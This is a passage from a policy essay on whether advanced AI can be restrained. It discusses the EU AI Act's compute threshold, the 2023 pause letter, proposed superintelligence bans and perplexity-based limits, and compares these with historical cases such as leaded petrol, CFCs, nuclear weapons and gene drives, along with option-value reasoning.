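The EU's AI Act uses a cruder test to decide which models need the most attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate the number before training starts with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

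Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about a month.

Computing power has a big practical advantage over capability as a test, because companies know it in advance and a model's poor test results don't change it. But it is only a proxy for danger, and a weaker one every year. As with limits on chips, more efficient training lets equally capable models fall below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies cross it with models that are no longer remarkable. Hardly any models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when negotiators settled on that number in December 2023, but Epoch AI counted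 more than 30 by mid-2025.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not dangerous. The threshold is therefore a first filter, and how useful it remains depends on whether officials keep revising it. The Delphi panel ranked such updating second only to resources for enforcement.

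A threshold without lasting political support can be revoked before it becomes obsolete. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What Europe delayed and what it didn't

The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It would have put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. They could correct this failure of foresight easily because the law had not yet passed.

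The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission did foresee, have run into more trouble. These systems were supposed to comply from August 2026, following technical standards that would explain how. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard did not appear until October 2026.

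In 2026 the EU therefore amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, a delay of sixteen months, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic, that the act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Ojanen and colleagues worried instead that simplification would take away tools the authorities need.

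The amendment also eased duties for smaller organisations and extended the bans to AI-generated child abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. Legislators can therefore both loosen and tighten the act, which makes it corrigible in Collingridge's sense, but the correction was slow for this field. More than six months passed between the Commission's proposal and the amendment's adoption. At METR's latest rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have nearly quadrupled in that time.

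The rules on general-purpose models applied from August 2025 and the fines from August 2026, both on schedule. Developers of the most capable models must address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

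The newest chapter, which covers the fastest-moving technology, took effect before the older high-risk rules. This is probably partly because it applies to few companies and lets them use the code of practice instead of finished standards. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of firms and require an agreed way to test many different products. Writing rules early caused less trouble than setting deadlines for technical work that nobody had done.

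It is still unclear whether the new powers will matter. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU's AI Office has also begun to track how far AI is automating AI research, a development the act's drafters had little reason to consider in 2021.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

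No major developer paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded a new AI company that year. Governments imposed no moratorium either, though Britain held the first international summit on AI safety within eight months. The letter probably helped make the subject respectable, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT's popularity were drawing attention to it anyway.

The Berg letter, which led to the biologists' halt of 1974, named two types of experiment, and its signatories included the people best able to do them. The pause letter covered any system "more powerful than GPT-4" without defining a measure of power, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it. Its six-month term was also arbitrary, because nobody could say what would make it safe to resume training in September 2023. Berg and his colleagues had asked for a halt until a meeting could assess the risks.

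### A ban and a compact

Later proposals target more advanced systems. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

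The precursor traits are the most important part of the bill, because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. They are also the hardest to write. The American magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use. Mirror life poses the same choice between an early limit and a late one, but an early limit on AI means giving up much more, because so many people already use it.

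Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This would target self-acceleration directly without restricting most products. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Congress would have to decide when help with research becomes self-improvement. A rule requiring human approval for each major training run would be easy to write, but companies could comply by just having someone sign a form.

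Britain is seeking broad agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Britain will promote it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

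The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over a ban in one country. But its agreements are not binding, and the announced principles do not name a capability at which development would have to stop. Disclosure and independent checks may be the most valuable parts, because states and companies that want to agree on a limit later will need some way to see what the others are doing, as the nuclear negotiators found.

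### A limit measured by perplexity

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the suggested yardstick is perplexity, the measure of prediction that Pachocki had published.

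To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that models may not go below without new safeguards.

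Perplexity is attractive as a tripwire because developers can measure it during training, before they have turned the model into a product, and it usually changes smoothly. It also does not require a separate test for each dangerous skill. Unlike a compute threshold, it would reflect better algorithms, because a more efficient model reaches the same perplexity with fewer operations.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious, because perplexity tracks only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning in the later stages can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions, so a company that had reached the limit could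 keep improving its models by moving computing power to those stages.

Perplexity would not be hard to game either. Training a model to be a helpful chatbot often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company could raise the model's perplexity without making it less able. The result also depends on which text the tester chooses, and an outside inspector would need text that the developer had never seen.

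Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models. By that standard AI passed human ability years ago, when it could do very little. Negotiators would have to work out which perplexity levels correspond to which dangerous skills, and do so again whenever training methods changed.

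It might work better to combine the two, using perplexity as an early signal and capability tests to decide what happens next. This would still require an agreement that binds competitors. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but the company frameworks show that such promises can weaken when a rival moves ahead.

### The case against early limits

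Many critics think limits of this kind address an imagined danger. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that talk of superintelligence rests on vague concepts and borrows heavily from science fiction. He complains that Nick Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how one would come to exist. He also complains that existential risk researchers prefer such scenarios to disasters for which there is plenty of data. Nordmann criticized nanotechnology ethics in a similar way. The caution is sound, since assemblers were never built.

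The forecasting record since 2022 weakens half of the argument. People who dismissed predictions of rapid progress as hype have been less accurate than those who extended the trend, and AI now has the measurable trend that assemblers lacked. The other half still holds, because capable systems are not necessarily uncontrollable and accurate forecasts of test scores do not show who is right about extinction. Grba's objection applies less to a limit tied to a demonstrated capability, such as help with biological weapons, than to one tied to superintelligence.

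Limits may also protect the companies that are already ahead. If compliance costs €10 million a year, a company with revenue of €10 billion will hardly notice, while a start-up might not survive. An agreement among leading laboratories about how fast to improve their products could resemble a cartel. The Delphi panel was more worried about a few companies gaining too much power than about the safety of advanced models. Thresholds based on computing power partly address the burden on small firms, because a firm that can afford to train above 10²⁵ operations is not small. A cap on the most capable models could also reduce the leaders' advantage, because the best downloadable model is about three months behind and its developers could catch up during a six-month halt.

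The remaining objection is that delay would harm people. In the 2026 survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, and a halt would postpone some of that benefit. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose only what stronger ones would have added, perhaps including treatments for diseases that current systems cannot help with. That loss could be large, but estimating it requires predicting what unbuilt models would do. Critics who reject limits as speculative therefore rely on speculation too when they estimate the harm from delay.

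## What separates the technologies that were steered from those that were not

Earlier attempts to restrain technologies had results that people can compare, while arguments about limits on AI involve a lot of guesswork about systems nobody has built. The table below covers eight cases. Governments withdrew two products, limited one weapon to a few states, and have so far done little to slow advanced AI. Several of the other cases are still undecided.

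| Technology | Conditions present | What people knew early | Who had to agree | Substitute | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Entrenchment | Lead was a poison, but nobody knew the effect of small doses | Each government could act alone | Yes, but worth little to the additive's maker | Gone from cars worldwide after 96 years |
| CFCs | Entrenchment | How they would destroy ozone | Nearly all countries, and fewer than two dozen producers | At once for sprays, later for other uses | Production ended after 36 years, with small exemptions |
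| Nuclear weapons | Rivalry, then entrenchment | Their power, and the likely arms race | Two governments at first, nine now | An ally's protection, for some states | Nine states have them |
| Genetic engineering | Diffusion | Possible hazards, but not their size | A few laboratories in 1974, hundreds of laboratories and clinics now | Embryo testing, for most couples | Recombinant DNA is routine; three edited children are known |
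| Gene drives and mirror life | Self-propagation | How they might spread, but not how they would behave in the wild | Whole regions for gene drives, a few laboratories for mirror life | Partial for gene drives, good for most uses of mirror life | No known release of a drive; no mirror cell exists |
| Nanotechnology | None strongly | Little about the feared machines, more about particles | Many firms, under ordinary product law | Depends on the product | The machines never appeared; regulators restrict some particles |
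| Neurotechnology | Diffusion of headsets, slight entrenchment | Threats to privacy and consent | A few implant makers, dozens of headset makers | Few, for paralysed patients | Early rules, mostly untested |
| Advanced AI | All five, though self-propagation only weakly | Many possible dangers, with wide disagreement about their size | A few companies, and above all the United States and China | None for most uses | Progress is speeding up |

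The number of parties who had to agree is a poor guide to how successfully a technology was steered. Leaded petrol needed no international agreement, yet it took the longest to bring under control. Early knowledge of the danger is not a much better guide, since the Chicago physicists predicted the nuclear arms race quite accurately and could not prevent it.

Substitutes seem to matter more. In both cases where governments withdrew a product, substitutes let drivers keep their cars and households keep their refrigerators. No government in the table has persuaded large numbers of people to give up a benefit they already had and could not get another way.

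Timing may matter too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail. The leaded petrol conference of 1925 and the United Nations talks of 1946 look like such moments.

The obstacles also differ in whether anyone can undo them later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible, including the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so inspectors would have far more places to watch once the model had been trained.

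Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and the ratings are his own judgement. But the older cases support the order he puts them in. Ethyl eventually lost its control over lead research and DuPont dropped its opposition to regulating CFCs, but nobody has ever erased the knowledge of how to splice DNA.

Rivalry is the hardest condition to rate, because it depends on what each side believes about the other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI will take more coordination than successful arms control did, since anyone who holds back risks "strategic elimination". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is less pessimistic in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence.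 The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes alone, 60 per cent if it lets its rival build it first, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

Suppose a country values surviving in a world it leads at 100, in a world it shares with its rival at 70, and in a world its rival leads at 40, with extinction at 0. After accounting for the risk of extinction, rushing alone is worth 50 on average, letting the rival win is worth 16, and going slowly together is worth 63. As with mirror bacteria, the country should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both governments also have to believe the warning, as they do with mirror bacteria, because one that puts the risk at 1 per cent would rush whatever the other did.

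### Parson's six types of risk

Parson sorts cases by the kind of risk instead of the kind of technology. For each, he asks whether people knew enough to choose a response and whether they could carry it out. He finds that industrial democracies have managed three types of risk fairly well and three badly.

The easiest risks are those with a familiar mechanism of harm, even if the technology is new. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. Most of the big successes in pollution control involve risks of this type.

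Parson's next group is complex systems with precaution built in, such as airlines and nuclear power stations. Engineers cannot calculate every route to a disaster, so knowledge is weak. Control is strong because there are few operators, they are technically competent, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety measures. Operators can add backup systems without knowing exactly which failure to expect.

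Parson defends including nuclear power by comparing its death toll with that of coal. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and one official estimate projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. By these figures, the United States would have saved lives by replacing those plants with Soviet reactors, even with three Chernobyls a year. The comparison leaves out the towns that people had to abandon, and estimates of the cancer deaths vary widely. Parson concedes that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons are less carefully controlled.

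The remaining successes involve extreme risks from scientific research itself. Besides recombinant DNA, he discusses experiments that made lethal flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and particle colliders that a few experts feared might start a process that destroyed the Earth. Nobody could calculate these risks reliably. But control was strong because the research was publicly funded and the community of researchers was small, which had also helped the halt of 1974 to hold.

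Parson himself says that these may not have been successes. The outcomes may have been due to luck, and the safety reviews may have been closer to a ritual than a real assessment.

One of the badly managed types is harm that occurs through a newly discovered mechanism, as with smog, acid rain, pesticides that build up in animals' fat, and the effect of CFCs on ozone. Scientists need time to agree on a new mechanism, and by then the product is usually in wide use. Its makers can mix self-interested objections with sincere scientific doubt, and outsiders struggle to tell the two apart. Parson thinks a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of delay than a new technology.

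Other risks are hard to manage because the harm depends on how people respond. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving. Parents who could enhance their children's intelligence might feel forced to do so because other parents were doing it. Regulators then have to deal with the behaviour of millions of people rather than the output of a few factories, and whether a product is dangerous can depend on who uses it.

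Loosely defined technologies cause the most confusion. "Artificial intelligence", "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology" each cover many activities with different risks, so laws that regulate them by name tend to restrict too much or too little. For example, researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work.

Parson's account fits several of the eight cases well. AI belongs to both of the last two types, and the 2023 pause letter ran into this problem of definition. Nanotechnology also fits, because arguments about the field as a whole achieved almost nothing, but regulators made progress once they dealt with particular ingredients in food and cosmetics.

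Lead was a familiar poison, so leaded petrol should have been easier to eliminate than CFCs, whose mechanism of harm was new, yet it took 60 years longer. Parson could answer that leaded petrol also involved a new mechanism, because he counts a mechanism as new when a known poison turns out to do harm at doses that people had thought safe. Leaded petrol would then fit his classification, but the classification would be less useful for prediction. In 1925 nobody could have said which type leaded petrol belonged to without already knowing what small doses did.

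Embryo editing is also an awkward case. It was a risk from research, but He Jiankui had private money, so the controls that Parson relies on were largely missing. Gene drives would change type on the day of release, because a funder can stop an experiment but nobody can stop the released organism. Nuclear weapons hardly fit at all, because states wanted them, even though their mechanism of harm is well understood and few factories make them. Parson writes mainly about environmental and safety risks and mentions arms races only in passing, as one way people might respond to an invention.

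### When bans hold

Sandberg looks at what happens when a government or treaty tries to prohibit a technology outright. He finds that bans can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious
- few people want it
- a single body decides and enforces.

Attempts to steer a technology tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

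Encryption shows how a ban fails. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption because it worried about criminals and foreign powers. But an encryption program is text that anyone can copy across a border, and businesses needed strong encryption to trade over the internet.

Most countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg thinks the ban has held because hardly anyone wants a clone. The ban on blinding lasers has also held partly because few want them, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors instead, which may get around part of the ban.

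A government can sometimes create a single point of control where none seemed to exist. Online gambling is cheap to offer, popular and spread across the world. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. The law kept the American market small, although determined gamblers found ways round it. AI chips may offer a similar point of control while so few companies can make them.

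Bans also affect law-abiding people more than others. Decades of drug prohibition greatly reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, while illegal production and use continued. A ban on a dangerous line of AI research might likewise stop universities and listed companies first, and secret government programmes last.

Biological weapons are a test of the opposite conditions, because the technology requires little infrastructure and many people can use it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the treaty's lack of inspectors to the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills and the peaceful uses of most biological tools. Sandberg's list includes the first two factors but not the third.

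Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the wider economy. An article in *War on the Rocks* applies this to biology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs, so inspectors would have to look closely, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. The article treats AI training clusters as an intermediate case. They are large industrial objects, unlike a fermenter, but their purpose is not obvious from outside.

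What people want can change, too. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the success of arms control depends partly on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. Disgust at a weapon can therefore partly substitute for low demand. This is a weak lesson for AI because few people find a useful assistant horrible.

Sandberg's conditions explain the mixed result with nuclear weapons, which states strongly want but need conspicuous plants to make. The success of the CFC ban is harder to explain, because millions of people used CFCs and nearly every country had to agree. It helped that there were few producers, but the condition missing from Sandberg's list is probably the availability of a substitute. Once there was another way to cool food, nobody had much reason to want CFCs in particular.

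Canada's ban on margarine, in force for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, needed none of the three conditions. Margarine was cheap and popular, but dairy farmers wanted it banned and had the political power to get their way. Sandberg observes that strong interest groups tend to drive attempts at prohibition. The public, which would bear most of the harm from a dangerous technology, is seldom as well organised as those farmers were.

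### Whether everything possible gets built

Sandberg's conditions concern the next few decades. Over the very long run, Bostrom's technology completion conjecture implies that no ban on an important capability can last unless technological development as a whole stops.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that a lack of funding only delays a line of research, because general knowledge and instruments keep improving until even a tiny effort succeeds. The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or if people could develop one but never did. Bostrom also notes that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture would still hold if every state learned how to make a mirror bacterium but none made one.

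The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion from history, that bans in effect only postpone a technology. In *The Futility of Prohibition* he reports finding only about 40 large-scale bans on technologies in the past thousand years, and says that newer bans have been shorter than older ones. But he measured only bans that had already ended, so recent bans would look short even if most of them were going to last for centuries. A ban that began in 1990 and collapsed after five years would be in his data, while one that began the same year and still holds would not.

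*Prohibition never works oh really 150 examples where it does* (Simon Chapman, 2026) lists nearly four times as many prohibitions as Kelly found, and suggests that even America's ban on alcohol did some good while it lasted. But neither list tests Bostrom's conjecture, because banning a product is different from never gaining the ability to make it.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many had thought them inevitable. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

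Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they hear much less about weapons that were never built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. Sometimes they are right, and he accepts that cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic quarrels explain many of his cases. Real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few. At one point Maas had about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still needed proper study.

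Some of them look doubtful already. He suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. A more likely reason seems to be that batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol.

The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three:

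- *Geoengineering*, here the release of particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists had blocked most research on it.
- *Nuclear power* became about ten times as expensive to build in the United States because of safety regulation.
- *Human challenge trials*, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethical rules and custom ruled them out until other trials had finished.

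These sums show that norms and regulators can hold back a valuable technology, but Korzekwa mainly doubts whether any particular actor was tempted to go ahead. A cooler planet would benefit nearly everybody, so no single company could charge for it, and a vaccine maker might have earned little from an extra month. AI companies, however, collect their revenue directly. These cases are therefore much weaker evidence than the trillions at stake suggest that societies can hold back a technology when its developers profit directly from it.

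Scientific taboos can also be fragile. After the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

### Delay, redirection and permanent avoidance

People who disagree about whether restraint works are often talking about different results. *Delay* means a technology arrives later than it otherwise would have. *Redirection* means people get much the same benefit in another form. *Permanent avoidance* means nobody ever builds the technology. Bostrom's conjecture rules out only the permanent avoidance of important capabilities.

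The 1974 halt was a short delay. CFCs and leaded petrol were cases of redirection, but only after decades of use. Heritable editing may be another, if couples continue to choose embryo testing. Nobody can point to a proven case of permanent avoidance, because we can say only that nobody has cloned a human or built Teller's bomb yet. For the same reason, no record of restraint, however long, could disprove the conjecture.

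A long delay is still worth a great deal to the people who live through it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* finds that most known worldwide pauses on technologies have lasted about 50 years, under ordinary governments and without a global police state. American companies completed no nuclear reactor begun between 1978 and 2013, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The essay argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, since innovation depends on a few places with the right people and money, while copying needs much less. This favours acting on mirror life now, before anyone creates it. It is less encouraging about AI, which already exists, so governments could only prevent stronger versions.

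A delay can also let protective technologies arrive first, which is the aim of differential technology development. But a delay can do harm too. If American nuclear plants would have replaced coal, then by Parson's own figures for coal pollution, the long pause in building them killed people.

Maas names four features that made past restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Advanced AI faces some public aversion but barely has the other three features. Its developers earn money from every intermediate version, unlike the developers of nuclear-powered aircraft.

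Technologies also differ in how much leakage from a ban people can tolerate. "None of the bans have been watertight," Sandberg writes, and most did not need to be. A few illegal tonnes of CFCs only slightly slow the ozone layer's recovery. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everybody. If so, a ban as effective as the best past bans could still fail.

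### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to separate causes. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them. Nuclear weapons and AI both involve rivalry, and the strongest states have no good substitute for either, so the table cannot show which of these two conditions matters more. Anyone filling it in also knows how most of the cases turned out, which makes it tempting to find strong conditions wherever control failed.

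All eight technologies are well known, usually because something went wrong or people feared it would. Missing are technologies that regulators handled quietly and dangerous ideas that someone dropped before anybody else heard of them. Adding these would probably make control look easier, though adding every fast-spreading technology that nobody thought to question might make it look harder.

Larger collections do not solve the problem, because the facts in them are often unreliable. Kelly writes that Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Maas says 250 years. Kelly also writes that China banned ocean-going ships for three centuries, but Sandberg calls the length and effect of those bans highly debatable.

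Whether a technology counts as steered also depends on when it is judged. In 1970, 45 years after the first conference on leaded petrol, the United States still had no national restriction on it, and it would have looked like a clear example of a runaway technology. The record on nuclear weapons looks fairly good today because no state has used one in war since 1945, but one war could reverse that judgement.

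## Choosing a response before the effects are known

People deciding about a new technology don't yet know its effects, but they can compare what they could lose by acting now with what they could lose by waiting to learn more. Economists worked out how to do this in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and then chose the option with the better total. Henry proved that this method leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk, because it ignores the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called *option value*.

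### When waiting pays

Suppose a technology would be worth 100 to society if harmless and −300 if harmful, and the chance of harm is 10 per cent. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 100 | −300 | 60 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy | 90 | −300 | 51 |
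| Deploy now, and withdraw after a year if harmful | 100 | −20 | 88 |

Waiting and learning beats immediate deployment by 21. The delay lowers the average result by 9 (60 − 51), but the information raises it by 30 (81 − 51). In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Anthony Fisher (1997) explains that waiting produces this gain only if people learn something in the meantime and can still change the decision. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had left the learning out.

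Waiting a year is the better choice as long as the chance that it settles the question is above 30 per cent. A moratorium with no research programme would probably fall below that threshold.

The best choice in the table is to deploy at once and withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. But its figure of 88 assumes that the harm appears within a year and that somebody is able and willing to act on it. If the chance of a successful withdrawal is below 75 per cent, waiting is better. Leaded petrol looked easy to withdraw in 1925, but nobody measured its harm properly for the next forty years. So it makes sense to wait when a step is irreversible and waiting will inform the decision, and otherwise to deploy in small, reversible stages.

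People who disagree about the danger can often still agree on this choice. With the numbers above, waiting until the effects are known is better than irreversible deployment whenever the chance of harm is above about 3 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent should both prefer to wait.

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate change, where money spent cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but warming continues while governments study the problem. Option value has also been hard to measure. The same chapter describes research on tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Option value is therefore more useful for checking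 a decision than as a number to add to the accounts.

### Small steps and speed limits

Many effects appear only when people use a technology, so society may learn nothing by waiting a year and may learn more from a trial. Suppose it deploys the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year and learns whether it is harmful. Society gets a tenth of that year's benefit if the technology is harmless, for a total of 91, and loses 30 if it is harmful. The average is 78.9, far better than deploying at full scale now or waiting and learning nothing.

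A company may choose differently. If it would bear only a tenth of any harm, deploying immediately is worth 87 to it and waiting to learn the truth is worth 81, so it deploys. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do about such a firm. In their model, the firm learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass, and it cannot scale the technology back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more than others do if things go well.

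They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, gives the regulator the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself given the evidence it has, and adjusts it as more evidence arrives. The firm may go slower. If it does, the public benefits on average, because a firm that worries less than the public about harm will hold back only for reasons that would make the public hold back too. Other policies can give the same guarantee, but only the speed limit leaves the regulator with no reason to abandon it later.

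The model has one firm and a regulator who can enforce any cap. It leaves out rivals and foreign governments, which are the main difficulty with AI. A speed limit also requires a technology that people can scale up gradually. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, notes that a staged decision preserves a real option only if the possible loss is bounded and a meaningful choice remains. A trial of a self-sustaining gene drive meets neither condition, because releasing a few mosquitoes could amount to a full release.

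### Matching responses to the five conditions

Where entrenchment is the concern, governments should keep alternatives alive while that is still cheap. In the subsidy example based on Arthur's model, the cost of reversing a technology's lead rose about fiftyfold as the lead grew from 4 users to 50. A government can fund a second design, buy some of its own equipment from a smaller supplier, or require competing products to work together. Drawing on Collingridge, Genus and Stirling also advise the state not to prop up a favoured design with subsidies and tax breaks.

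Supporting an alternative to the leading technology costs money that will look wasted if the leading technology turns out to be fine, and dividing the market between them reduces economies of scale. This approach fails if nobody has a reason to develop the alternative, as happened with alcohol as a cure for engine knock.

Rivalry can make it impractical to wait. If a rival will deploy the technology this year anyway, a country that holds back gives up the benefit and still suffers any harm that crosses its borders. Verification makes waiting practical again by letting each side see that the other is waiting too. But it requires access to factories, computers and staff, which exposes military and commercial secrets. It fails when signs of cheating come too late for a response, or when each side is already almost sure that the other will cheat. Sandberg counts trustworthy tools for checking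 compliance among the technologies worth developing early. Governments can start developing these tools before they have agreed on anything else.

The spread of a technology is easiest to slow by controlling its inputs before they become cheap. When *Social Control of Technological Risks* appeared, companies were starting to sell gene-editing kits for about $200, and enthusiasts expected thousands of people to design microbes at home. Parson saw only two broad choices for governments, which were to intervene earlier in research to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities or to "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine."

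Companies that make DNA to order are one such control point, because they can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens before filling it. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and screening catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to look into more than 10,000 innocent orders for each malicious one they caught. Better software could reduce that number, but screening fails altogether if one supplier doesn't do it. Sandberg adds that screeners need to do more than match orders against a list of known pathogens, and that benchtop machines for making DNA will need their own safeguards.

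Nothing that spreads by itself should be released without prior consent from the places it could reach. As with malaria gene drives, the hard part is agreeing on whose consent is enough, and a refusal can lead to deaths. The rule also doesn't protect against accidents or people who ignore it. Self-limiting gene drives make consent easier to give, because a region can try one and then stop. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded work on ways to block gene editing, reverse it and clean up engineered genes that have escaped. If these methods worked reliably in the wild, a release would be closer to the last row of the table than the first.

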